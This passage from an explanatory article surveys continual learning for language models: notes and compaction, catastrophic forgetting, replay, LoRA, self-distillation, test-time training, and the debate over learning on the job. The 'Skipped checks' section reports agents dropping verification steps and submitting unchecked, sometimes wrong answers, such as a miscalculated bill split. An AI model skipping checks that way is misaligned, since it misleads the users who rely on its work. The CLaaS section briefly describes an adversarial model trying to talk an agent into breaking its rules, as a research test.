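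Frequent compaction may avoid much of this loss. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that leading models lost little or no accuracy on a broad range of long tasks when software kept their contexts short. Performance on long software tasks held up even when the model took at most one action before starting a new context. Running leading open models with longer contexts can also cost up to seven times as much.

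Epoch's board game results are similar, with one exception. Epoch ran five models with both a 250,000-token limit and a much higher one. Four did at least as well with the lower limit, including GPT-5.5, which did 13.3 percentage points better. The fifth, Claude Fable 5, did 11.9 points worse. Whether a longer history helps seems to depend on the model, so a design that suits one release may not suit the next.

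### Writing notes for a fresh instance

When contexts are short, a model depends more on its summary or notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* explains why good notes are hard to write. The model has to work out what it knows now that a fresh instance won't know. To do that, it must separate what it learned in context from what was already in its weights, although both are equally available to it while it works. A note that databases have tables is useless because a fresh instance already knows that. A note that says "divide prices by 100" is useful, but it will cause errors if it leaves out that only electronics prices are in cents.

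Notes also need upkeep. Generality Labs audited Epoch's board game and found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes rather than long-term strategy. The auditors suggested forcing the agents to reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch declined because it regards keeping notes in order as part of the ability it wants to measure.

Other evidence suggests that models can use good notes when they have them. In Tablan's experiment, Mistral Large passed 28.9% of attempts when it read the rules Sonnet 5 had accumulated, compared with 17.0% when it learned from its own corrected attempts. The main reason is probably that Sonnet 5 had solved more of the tasks and so had more working rules to pass on, but Mistral Large was able to apply those rules despite its own poor record.

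The post argues that notes could be enough for most jobs, using the example of a model with a million-token window, half reserved for the current task and half for notes. At ten tasks a day and 1,000 tokens of notes per task, the space would last 50 days, and by then a new release may be able to compress the notes. At a tenth of that rate, it would last more than a year. The calculation assumes that a model works as well with half a million tokens of notes in its window as with none, which the measurements in *ATLAS* make doubtful for many models. The post also suggests keeping most of the detail in documents that the model opens when needed. This is more promising, but it depends on the model opening them at the right time.

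The post also proposes a way to train the skill. After a task, one instance writes notes, and fresh instances with those notes in their context attempt the same task, similar tasks and unrelated ones. The reward is their combined results minus a small penalty for length. The similar tasks would reward lessons that generalise, and the unrelated ones would teach the model when to ignore its notes. The author had not tried this, but developers already have good reason to train models to write better summaries, because compaction depends on the same skill.

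## Learning by changing the weights after deployment

Notes take up space in the context window, and a person or model has to put each one into words. A developer could instead update the model's weights by training it further on data from its work. The wholesaler's agent would then divide prices by 100 even with nothing about cents in its context. The best-known problem with updating weights is catastrophic forgetting.

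### Why new training damages old abilities

A model with two weights is enough to show how forgetting happens. Suppose it predicts a parcel's shipping fee by adding w₁ dollars if the parcel is heavy and w₂ dollars if it is going abroad. Both weights start at zero. The first training examples are all heavy parcels going abroad, which cost $20 to ship. Training moves the weights equally, so both reach 10 and the model predicts the correct fee.

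The firm then trains the model on heavy parcels that stay in the country, which cost $15. After each example, training changes each weight by

change in wᵢ = −η × (prediction − true fee) × xᵢ

where η is a small step size and xᵢ is 1 if the parcel has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. The model's first prediction is $10, which is too low, so w₁ rises until it reaches 15. The other weight never moves, because x₂ is 0 in every new example. The model now gets domestic parcels right but predicts $25 for a heavy parcel going abroad. All its training data was correct, and it still lost a correct answer, because both answers depend on w₁.

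Weights of 15 and 5 would have given both fees correctly. Training would have found them if the firm had mixed some of the old examples in with the new ones. Developers can shuffle their data in pretraining, but a model learning on the job gets its experience in the order it happens.

A language model has billions of weights, and each one affects many facts and skills, so training the model on refund policies may make it worse at arithmetic. Limited capacity can also contribute to forgetting. *Nested Learning* (2025) describes forgetting as a natural result of compression, in which a network has to lose some information to store more.

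### Losing the ability to learn

Training can also make a network worse at learning new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. One cause is that individual units can get stuck. Many networks contain units that pass on a signal only when it is positive. If a large update leaves such a unit with a negative signal for every input, it always outputs zero and training no longer changes its weights. As more units get stuck, fewer are left to learn with.

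Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They trained image networks on a long series of tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of object apart. With standard training, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a simple linear model achieves. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, supplements ordinary training by regularly resetting a tiny share of the least useful units to new random values. Networks trained this way kept learning through the whole series. These networks were far smaller than a language model, and it is unclear how much a language model would need the remedy.

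### Whether large models suffer less

A blog post, *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, argues that researchers spent years on the wrong problems because they studied small networks. Developers already train large language models in several stages on very different material, from web text to worked examples to reinforcement learning, which would fail if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before or left it unable to learn more.

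The post gives several reasons why this kind of learning does work. In wider networks, different tasks tend to change different weights, so they interfere less. Pretrained networks forget less than networks trained from scratch, and this advantage grows with size. Common training techniques such as weight decay, which keeps weights from growing too large, help preserve plasticity. When a network seems to have forgotten something, its inner layers sometimes still hold the information, and retraining the output layer can recover it.

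This is a good argument that neural networks can learn in sequence to some extent. But developers choose the material for each stage, can mix in older data, and test the model before release. A model that learns from a stream of customers' requests has none of these protections. The evidence on size is also mixed, since Fallah and colleagues cite a study in which larger language models forgot more. The experiments below also found severe forgetting in pretrained models with one to seven billion weights, which are large by the standards of older research but small next to the leading models.

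### Replay and synthetic text

In replay, the remedy from the shipping example, the developer mixes old examples into the new training data. This works well, but Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that the amount of replay needed grows as a model gains experience. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model may also lack the original training data and have to use a substitute.

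Replay protects old knowledge, but models still learn very little from reading something once. In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2025) tried to teach an eight-billion-weight model the contents of 265 articles and short books, 1.3 million tokens in all. They tested it on 4,609 multiple-choice questions, which it had to answer without seeing the texts. It scored 39.5% at first and 38.2% after further training on the texts themselves.

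They then used GPT-4 to write much more text about the same material. Their method, EntiGraph, lists the people, things and ideas in a document, then has GPT-4 describe how pairs and triplets of them are related. This produced 455 million tokens, or 350 for every token of the original. Training on these, with ordinary web text mixed in as replay, raised the score to 56.2%.

The synthetic text contains no new information, but Yang and colleagues suggest that it helps by rearranging what is already in the source text. If one passage connects A with B and another connects B with C, a model trained on both may still fail to connect A with C. EntiGraph generates a passage that connects A with C directly. Plain paraphrases don't add this connection, and they helped much less.

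For a firm with a handbook, though, having the model look things up is still hard to beat. When software retrieved relevant passages for each question, the original model scored 60.4%, and training on 455 million tokens raised the score only to 62.6%.

### Changing fewer weights

If damage comes from changing weights that other abilities use, one remedy is to change fewer of them. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A model stores its weights in large tables called matrices, and LoRA replaces each chosen matrix W with

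W + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For a W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B might have 16 columns and A 16 rows. Training then adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8%. The developer can store this adapter as a small separate file and remove it to get the original model back.

Removing an adapter undoes the forgetting, but it also removes everything the model learned through it. While the adapter is in use, it affects the calculations that the model's old abilities depend on, so those abilities can still suffer. Lin and colleagues taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts one after another, then tested it on Natural Questions, a set of unrelated factual questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights and by 71% with LoRA.

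With their method, sparse memory finetuning, the score fell by only 11%, and the model learned the new facts at least as well. The method needs an unusual architecture. Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a feedforward network, which processes every token separately. Lin and colleagues replaced the feedforward network in the twelfth of 22 layers with a memory of a million slots. Each token triggers four lookups, and each lookup uses only a few dozen slots.

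Training only the slots that a new fact activates is not enough, because some of them also serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore give each slot a score:

score = (share of this batch's lookups that go to the slot) × log((N + 1) / (n + 1))

N is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, here 1,000, and n is the number of those batches in which the slot was active. Suppose a slot gets 2% of the lookups for a new fact but was active in all 1,000 ordinary batches. Its score is 0.02 × log(1), which is zero. A slot that gets only 0.5% of the lookups but was active in just nine ordinary batches scores 0.005 × log(100.1), or about 0.023. Training changes the 500 slots with the highest scores and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

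The percentages make the result look more dramatic than it is, because the ordinary model probably started at only about 0.14 out of 1 on Natural Questions, judging by runs in which training barely changed its score. Lin and colleagues also used a different training algorithm for their own method than for the other two, but this doesn't seem to explain the gap. When they used the algorithm from their own method for full fine-tuning, a run that reached 0.65 on the new facts still fell to 0.01 on Natural Questions.

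The bigger limitation is that they tested only the learning of facts, which an agent could just as well keep in a file. They acknowledge this and say their real goal is for agents to get better at work such as programming, where it is hard to know what to look up. Most existing models also lack memory slots. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to add them to ordinary open models and reports less damage to old abilities than with full fine-tuning.

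### Learning from the model's own outputs

How much a model forgets also depends on where its training examples come from. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared fine-tuning on written examples with reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts. Both methods could reach the same performance on a new task, but the models trained by reinforcement learning kept far more of their earlier abilities.

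Suppose a model answers a question correctly in style A 60% of the time, correctly in style B 30% of the time, and incorrectly the other 10%. Reinforcement learning makes the correct answers the model already gives more likely, so it may end up using style A 67% of the time and style B 33%. But fine-tuning on written examples that all use style B pushes the model towards using B every time. The model becomes equally accurate but changes much more than it needs to.

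Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the size of such a change. For new probabilities q and old probabilities p, it is

D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log(q(y) / p(y))

summed over all possible answers y. It comes to about 0.11 for the model that still uses both styles and 1.20 for the one that always uses B. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, for a simplified case with right and wrong answers, that reinforcement learning settles on the correct solution with the smallest divergence from the starting model.

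They also found that divergence on the new task predicts how much a model forgets on old ones. In a small image network, the divergence defined above accounted for 93% of the variation in forgetting, or 96% with p and q swapped. The size of the change in the weights accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. In language models with three billion weights, the swapped version accounted for 71%. In another test on the image network, the researchers chose written labels that kept divergence as low as possible, and fine-tuning on them caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is the strongest evidence that divergence matters more than the training method. Nobody knows yet whether the relationship holds in the largest models.

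Reinforcement learning needs a reward, though, and a supervisor is more likely to supply a corrected example than a score. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to train on such examples while still using the model's own attempts:

1. The model attempts a task without help.
2. The same model, now with a worked example in its context, computes how probable each token of that attempt would have been.
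3. Training shifts the unaided model's probabilities towards those of the model that has the example.

In the notation used earlier, training makes p(y | x; θ) more like p(y | x, h; θ), where h is the worked example. This turns what the model learns in context into a lasting change in its weights. In the wholesaler's case, the copy of the model that has the remark about cents in its context would train the copy that doesn't have it.

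The researchers tested self-distillation on a model with seven billion weights, using about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025, which the model had not seen before. After self-distillation, the model answered 89% of direct questions correctly in every detail, compared with 80% after fine-tuning on written answers. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 98% after self-distillation and 80% after fine-tuning. After training on the plain articles, it scored only 9% on the direct questions. Again, the original model did slightly better when software supplied the right article, scoring 91% on the direct questions and 100% on the indirect ones.

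The advantage of self-distillation over ordinary fine-tuning is clearer for skills. The researchers trained one model on science questions, software tool use and medical reasoning in turn. With self-distillation, the model kept each skill while learning the next, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning it began to lose each one as soon as training moved on. They also fine-tuned a model that reasons at length before answering on short medical answers. Its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%, apparently because it had learned to reason less. Self-distillation on the same data instead raised accuracy to 43.7%.

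Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. It also requires a model that learns well from context. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a model with three billion weights, but four points better with seven billion and seven points better with 14 billion, which is encouraging for larger models. The worked examples came from experts, and the trained model still forgot some of what it knew. It also sometimes opened an answer with "Based on the text..." when it had been given no text.

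A later paper, *iSDFT* (2026), describes the original method as extreme because it trains the model to match the probabilities of its better-informed copy completely, and proposes moving the model only part of the way toward them. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a theoretical analysis, finds little difference between self-distillation and ordinary fine-tuning when a model has only one task to learn. If that is right, the main reason to use self-distillation is to protect what the model already knows.

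### Models that update themselves while reading

The methods described so far add training to a finished model. Some researchers have instead designed models that change part of their own weights as they read. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that attends only to the most recent 8,000 tokens and updates its weights to retain some of the earlier text.

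As the model reads, it predicts each next token, just as in pretraining. After every 1,000 tokens, software uses the errors to update the weights:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η × (average gradient of the error over the last 1,000 tokens)

The gradient measures how fast the error rises or falls as each weight changes, so subtracting it from the weights reduces the error. A text of 128,000 tokens produces 128 of these updates. They change only feedforward networks in the last quarter of the layers, and each of those layers also has a second feedforward network that stays frozen to protect what the model learned in pretraining. Developers also use pretraining to find starting weights that work well after these updates, rather than before them.

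Tandon and colleagues tested self-updating models with 125 million to three billion weights. On texts of 128,000 tokens, the largest model predicted text slightly better than a comparable model with full attention and processed it 2.7 times as fast. But it was very poor at finding a specific detail. On three tests that hide a number or code in a text of that length, it succeeded 6%, 5% and 3% of the time, compared with 99%, 86% and 64% for the model with full attention.

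Those low figures are about what one would expect if the updates preserved no exact details. The attention window covers 8,000 of the 128,000 tokens, or about 6%, so a detail in a random place falls inside it about 6% of the time. A model with the same window and no updates scored nearly the same. The updates seem to capture what a text is about and how it is written, which helps with prediction, but lose exact details a clerk would need, such as an order number. The model also starts each new text from the same initial weights, so what it learns from one text doesn't carry over to the next unless someone saves the updated weights.

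Researchers at Google have proposed a broader version of the idea in *Nested Learning*. As *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains, attention in an ordinary transformer adapts to every new token, while the feedforward weights never change after training. *Nested Learning* introduces Hope, an architecture that adds blocks that update at different rates between these extremes. Fast blocks pick up new information, and slower ones may gradually absorb what proves lasting.

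The largest Hope model has 1.3 billion weights. The researchers also built a hybrid by replacing the feedforward networks of an existing model with eight billion weights and keeping its ordinary attention. They tested it on material about two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, presented one after the other. An ordinary model learning from context lost the first language when given the second, while the hybrid with three update speeds retained nearly all of it. But transformers with full attention still did better than the version of Hope without it on short recall tests and searches for hidden details. Hope and test-time training therefore look more useful alongside attention than as replacements for it.

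### Training an agent while it works

Fallah and colleagues' *CLaaS*, a preprint from June 2026, comes closer to learning on the job because it trains an agent on its own work while the agent keeps working. One GPU runs the agent and another trains it. The system stores each finished conversation and its score in a replay buffer. A training program repeatedly draws random samples from the buffer, updates a LoRA adapter, and loads the new version into the running agent.

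Standard reinforcement learning often compares many attempts at the same task, but a real customer conversation happens only once. The system therefore keeps each conversation in the buffer and reuses it for several updates. Reusing a conversation for too long causes problems because it came from an earlier version of the agent. With one training method, performance improved as the system kept conversations longer, up to 25 updates, and became unstable beyond that.

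The agent, a model with eight billion weights, had to obey a set of complex rules while a second model, acting as a user, tried to persuade it to break them. The second model adapted as the agent improved. The agent faced 100 scenarios in five groups of 20. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the agent kept to the rules. Forgetting is the average drop, in percentage points, from the agent's best earlier result on a group.

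| Method | Later groups, not yet seen | All groups, at the end | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | not applicable | 27.2 | not applicable |
| Earlier examples in context | 28.3 | 24.1 | 8.9 |
| Weight updates, PPO | 37.6 | 49.0 | 5.4 |
| Weight updates, REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 43.9 | 8.3 |
| Weight updates, self-distillation | 61.2 | 75.2 | 4.2 |

PPO and REINFORCE++ are standard reinforcement learning methods that use only the score. The self-distillation method can also use feedback in words, which probably explains part of its lead. The figures for groups not yet seen are the most informative, because the final test repeats scenarios the agent has trained on. On those unseen groups, self-distillation still did more than twice as well as learning from context.

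This is probably the most direct evidence that updating weights during a job can beat putting experience in the context window, but it covers only one task and one fairly small model. Earlier examples barely helped that model, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained a good deal from its history on Continual Learning Bench, so the comparison might look different with a leading model. A program also scored every conversation, and many jobs have no such program. "Forgetting" here means forgetting earlier scenarios in the same task, so the table doesn't show whether the agent became worse at other tasks, such as writing spreadsheets.

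### Reciting a new fact and using it

Most of these experiments test new knowledge with fairly direct questions. An agent might correctly answer that the database stores prices in cents and still write a query that ignores it. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, introduces ImprintBench to test for this. It draws on news events, changes to open-source software and the changing histories of individual users, and covers six abilities:

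- **Acquisition** means learning the new fact at all.
- **Temporal update** means dropping an old fact that is no longer true, such as a supplier's former address.
- **Referential resolution** means recognising what an indirect description refers to, for example "the supplier that moved in March".
- **Multi-hop** questions require combining the new fact with others, such as working out which deliveries will now cross a border.
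- **Implicit relevance** means using the fact when nobody mentions it, for instance when planning a delivery route.
- **Boundary awareness** means recognising what the system hasn't learned, rather than guessing.

The wholesaler examples are illustrations, not test items. Tests on ImprintBench showed common failures both in systems that retrieve stored text and in systems that update weights, which weakens the argument that moving knowledge into the weights is enough to make a model use it well. Self-distillation's 98% on indirect questions about disasters is a strong result, but those questions still asked about disasters. Using knowledge that is only implicitly relevant is harder, and it may matter more at work, where a request rarely names every fact it depends on.

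### Weight updates in commercial products

The clearest known commercial case is Cursor Tab, the frequently retrained programming tool described earlier. Its developers reward accepted suggestions and penalise rejected ones. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns an average of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. Training therefore teaches the model to show a suggestion only when users have at least a 25% chance of accepting it.

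Cursor reported in 2025 that a new model trained in this way made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Some of that rise would come from leaving out doubtful suggestions, but knowing when not to interrupt is useful to learn from experience. The short cycle also helps for the reason given in *RL's Razor*, since each round of training uses outputs from a very recent version of the same model.

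Cursor Tab's users all share what it learns, so when programmers at one firm reject a kind of suggestion, they slightly change what programmers everywhere see. This works for habits most programmers have in common. It would not teach the model one firm's naming rules, because that firm supplies only a tiny part of the training data, and programmers at other firms may reject suggestions that its programmers accept.

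Training separately for each user or firm would avoid this, but it requires separate weights for each, which costs more than serving everyone the same copy. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* stated in 2026 that no frontier model could yet learn by updating its weights after release. According to the post, weight updates are more likely to appear first where many users can share them, but companies might one day pay for models trained continually on their own code, documents and internal messages. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* also suggests that the obstacles may be mostly practical and will shrink as smaller models become more capable.

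A firm can already build a slower version of this with the fine-tuning services that providers sell. It could collect its agent's corrected work, train its own adapter every few weeks and switch to the new adapter if it performs better. The firm would then have to run the checks that a laboratory normally does before a release. Besides testing the agent on recent refunds to see whether it had learned the new policy, the firm would need a much broader set of tests to find out what the agent had forgotten.

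## Whether doing a whole job requires learning in the weights

Training an adapter every few weeks is worthwhile only if notes can't achieve the same result. Dwarkesh Patel argues that for most jobs they can't. He first made the case in June 2025, in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. (He has defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that could fully automate 95% of office jobs.) He had spent over a hundred hours building language model tools to help produce his podcast. The tools tidied transcripts, picked clips to post and helped write essays, and he rated them five out of ten. It bothered him more that they never improved. A human editor would have learned from his comments, but with a model he could only keep rewording the instructions.

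*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) added an example from a dinner conversation. A biologist said that her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argues that nobody will build one training pipeline for the way a single laboratory prepares its slides and another for its next small task, when a person can learn both from a few remarks. He restated the case in June 2026 in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, which compares current models to a brilliant graduate student who has done endless case studies but never an internship.

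Across the three essays, the argument has four steps:

1. Competence at a job depends on local knowledge, much of it tacit, meaning that the people who have it can't fully put it into words.
2. This knowledge comes to light only when the system is at work.
3. A context window can't hold enough of it, and notes can't compress enough of it.
4. A system that does whole jobs must therefore store what it learns in its weights.

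Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that continual learning is important, according to Transformer. In an interview with Patel in November 2025, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*, a commentary on the interview, reports that he pictures a superintelligence as a brilliant 15-year-old who arrives ready to learn any job instead of already knowing them all. This supports the idea that learning has to continue after release. But poor generalisation would be a problem for weight updates too, since a system that generalises badly needs many examples whether it stores what it learns in its weights or elsewhere.

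### The case against Patel

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, replied in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that Patel wants language models to resemble people more than they need to. He compares the industry to aircraft designers who have given up on building a bird and are turning the Wright brothers' aeroplane into a 737. He expects language model systems to learn continually, though not as people do. He also expects larger systems with better access to context to produce something indistinguishable from human learning, without any special breakthrough.

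The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, also quoted by Transformer, thinks models would have a transformational impact even if they stayed at about their present level and never gained continual learning. Patel disagrees with that too. But he could be wrong about the impact and still be right about jobs, because a technology can transform an economy without doing anyone's whole job.

People at Anthropic have been more optimistic about continual learning itself. Amodei has said the problem may be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

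Patel's June 2026 essay fairly describes the optimists' reasoning. Training is very inefficient, but a developer pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Users care about how well the model learns within a session, and that keeps improving. If a new employee needs six months to become useful, perhaps a model could hold six months of experience in its context window. *When Memories Get Good* similarly forecasts that ordinary progress in notes and long contexts will make this kind of learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

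### How much of a job is local and tacit

Patel is surely right that jobs depend on local knowledge. He observes that a worker does a hundred things a day that need judgment and context, and these differ from person to person and day to day.

But local knowledge is often easy to write down. Only the wholesaler's staff know that the database stores prices in cents, but they can explain it in one sentence. They can do the same for much of what a newcomer asks in the first month, such as who approves refunds and which supplier delivers late. Patel's argument works only if a large part of the job consists of knowledge that is both local and hard to express.

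The macrophage is a better example, because the biologist probably couldn't write a rule for recognising one. She could still put 30 labelled images of dots from her own slides into the context, and a model that accepts images could judge the next dot by comparing it with those. This might not work well enough, but Patel's essay describes a conversation and not a test, so the example doesn't show that this approach would fail.

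Cursor Tab shows that weight updates can teach a skill that would be hard to write as a rule, in this case judging when a suggestion is worth showing. But it learned from a huge number of users, and no single employer could supply nearly as much data.

### What only comes to light at work

Most local knowledge becomes available only when the work starts. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed make a more general claim, the big world hypothesis. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises it as the idea that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent has to keep updating its approximations. Sutton and Javed have a stake in the claim because they have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that do this.

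Patel also points out that developers pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argues that this would be pointless if models could soon learn such things on the job, so developers must expect that models won't. He also considers a simpler explanation, that it is cheaper to teach a common skill once than to have every customer's copy learn it separately. He accepts this for browsers but not for skills specific to one company. That seems right, but it means we can infer little about what developers expect from their spending on browser and Excel training.

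Patel's June 2026 essay adds that 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computing goes to serving customers and does almost nothing to improve the model, although that is where the model's real mistakes show up. This is a good argument for a developer who wants one model to learn from a million jobs, but the wholesaler needs an agent that has learned one job. Patel also says that a KV cache can't keep growing as a system learns from more users. That is a problem for the developer but not for the wholesaler, whose agent doesn't need to remember other firms' refunds.

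A reader's comment under *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* suggests how a developer could collect such lessons without a new kind of learning. Many copies of a model would work for customers and report which skills they lacked. Other copies would build practice environments for those skills, and the developer would train the next version on them. The commenter accepts that this might take a thousand times as much data as a person needs, but thinks tens of thousands of copies could gather it faster than a person learns. This approach would not work for something like winning a war, since nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. Patel also lists skills that a model can't rehearse in simulation, such as running an election campaign.

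### Six months in a context window

A context window is far too small to hold an employee's first six months of work. If the wholesaler's agent handled 40 requests a day and each added 5,000 tokens, it would accumulate 25 million tokens in 125 working days, 25 times what a million-token window holds. At 64 gigabytes per 128,000 tokens, the figure given earlier for one small model, the KV cache would take up about 12,500 gigabytes.

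So the agent would have to compress the record. Patel argues that people compress all the time as they learn, and that this helps them generalise. But notes compress too, and half a million tokens of them would be 50 times shorter than the full record of those six months. Both sides accept that the agent must compress, but they disagree about whether text can keep what matters.

Patel doubts that models trained on short tasks will learn well over long ones. He cites a remark by Amodei that a model may do worse on contexts longer than those it trained on, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. A larger window also doesn't guarantee that a model can use what is in it. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, ran agents through chains of linked steps in an email program. A small Gemini model with a million-token window completed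 7% of the three-step chains, while a DeepSeek model with a 128,000-token window completed 30%. The models differ in more than their windows, but the larger window didn't make up for the other differences.

### Comparing context and weights on the same work

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time*, tested learning from context and learning in the weights side by side. The researchers, from Apple and UC San Diego, gave one open model, Qwen3.5-9B, a total of 109 tasks in four settings:

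- 22 bugs in xarray, a software library
- 21 file-handling tasks in a suite of simulated apps
- 22 measurements in a simulated laboratory that the agent controls by typing commands
- 44 faulty queries to one financial database

The tasks in each setting shared the same code, apps, laboratory or database, so lessons from one could help with the next. The researchers ran the tasks in each setting in five random orders. The agent made 16 parallel attempts at each new task, and only these counted towards its score. It then learned from the results and practised on the same task before moving on. The score therefore shows how much the earlier tasks helped with a new one.

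To learn from context, the agent reread transcripts of its earlier attempts and their outcomes, up to about 76,000 tokens. The best policy kept one successful attempt per task and stopped adding transcripts when the space ran out.

The agent learned in its weights by training a LoRA adapter with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO compares each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts at the same task. It then makes the steps in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

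The table shows the average percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Method | Software bugs | App tasks | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| GRPO alone | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Best context policy | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Both | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Context alone produced about 90% of the improvement the two methods achieved together. GRPO added only 2.2 points to the best context policy, and much of that came from one of the five task orders, where the gain was 6.7 points. In the other four orders, the change ranged from −0.6 to 2.5 points. Including the other context policies strengthens the evidence that GRPO helps. It raised the mean under all four, and under the weakest policy it added 6.3 points and improved the result in all 20 combinations of setting and order.

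The kind of training also matters. With SDPO, a form of self-distillation in which the teacher copy sees a successful attempt or feedback, the mean was 27.1%, slightly lower than with no learning. Self-distillation easily beat learning from context in Fallah and colleagues' experiment, but the agent there had to resist persuasion. Old transcripts are probably less useful for that than for finding the right table in a database.

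The agents did surprisingly well with very little experience in context. Under the two policies that kept both failed and successful attempts, the context had room for only about three to six of the 21 earlier bugs by the time the agent reached the last one. These agents still succeeded 36% to 39% of the time, compared with 13% without learning. Patel's claim that context can't hold enough looks wrong for a series this short.

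However, the agent may have learned general habits from the transcripts, such as finishing within the limit of 40 turns, rather than local knowledge. In a further test, transcripts from each of the other three settings also improved its results on software bugs, even though one of those settings, a simulated laboratory, can't have taught it anything about xarray. Agents with transcripts also left fewer attempts unfinished. The large gains are therefore weaker evidence about whole jobs than they seem.

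Two other results favour learning in the weights. On the database tasks, which formed the longest series, GRPO alone did slightly better than the best context policy. The difference is tiny, but it is consistent with the weights mattering more once experience outgrows the context. The researchers also took agents that had used both methods, removed the transcripts or restored the original weights, and retested them on tasks they had already practised. One such agent fixed the software bugs in 43.8% of attempts. Its success rate fell to 32.1% without the transcripts, and to 23.6% with the transcripts but the original weights. Some of this may be memory of particular bugs, but what the adapter had learned was clearly still useful without the transcripts.

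### Skipped checks

Agents that learned from context also finished sooner. Some of the steps they skipped were unnecessary. In the app tasks, they almost stopped looking up documentation, because the transcripts already showed how to use the apps. But on the database tasks, they increasingly submitted a corrected query without running any query first. They submitted both more correct answers and more wrong ones than agents without learning.

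Adding GRPO restored some of the checks without bringing back the unnecessary lookups. On the database tasks, the share of attempts that included a test query fell at first, then recovered towards the level of agents without learning. On the app tasks, more attempts ended with the agent reading back the result of its changes.

One app task was to split a $119 electricity bill equally among four people and request a share from each of the other three. In one attempt that relied on context alone, the agent requested $31.25 from each and submitted its work without checking. That is a quarter of $125, so the agent may have copied the amount from an earlier bill. In an attempt that used both context and GRPO, the agent calculated $29.75 and read back all three requests before submitting. Ten of 16 attempts succeeded with context alone, and all 16 succeeded with both.

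Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that GRPO can correct a shortcut that old transcripts encourage, because it rewards success on the current task. They do not claim that the extra checks caused the higher scores. On one database task, agents with context and GRPO ran a test query in all 16 attempts and succeeded in two, while agents with context and SDPO never ran one and succeeded in six.

This is a more promising argument for Patel's side than the limited size of the context window. An agent can copy the wrong thing from a transcript even when the transcript fits in the window, and training can change how the model uses it. A written instruction to test every query might have had the same effect, but the researchers didn't try that. Their context policies replayed raw transcripts and never summarised them or drew out general rules.

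The study has other limits. The model is small, each series had only 21 to 44 tasks, and a program graded every attempt. In two longer series, with 32 and 64 tasks, adding GRPO to context gained 6.4 and 4.3 points, but the researchers used only one task order for each, so these gains are less certain than the main results.

*Harness-Model Collaboration for Long-Horizon Continual Learning* (2026) reports a much larger benefit from training, in the same simulated laboratory but with a wider range of tasks. A model with eight billion weights was trained to carry out stored strategies that its harness gave it, and its score rose from 38.1 to 60.5 over four rounds. With the harness but no training, the model averaged about 38.3, hardly better than the 37.6 it scored with neither. Written strategies helped this model little until it was trained to apply them, whereas raw transcripts helped Mirtaheri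 and colleagues' model a great deal. The benefit of changing the weights therefore seems to depend on how much the model gains from stored text alone.

### New fields and changing facts

It also depends on what the agent has to learn. Harrington and colleagues compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B, another small open model. Two keep lessons as text. ACE maintains the playbook described earlier, and GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's standing instructions and keeps the versions that score best. Four methods train the weights, including GRPO and a version of self-distillation. The other two, which compress text into stored numbers or temporary weight changes, taught the model little that was new.

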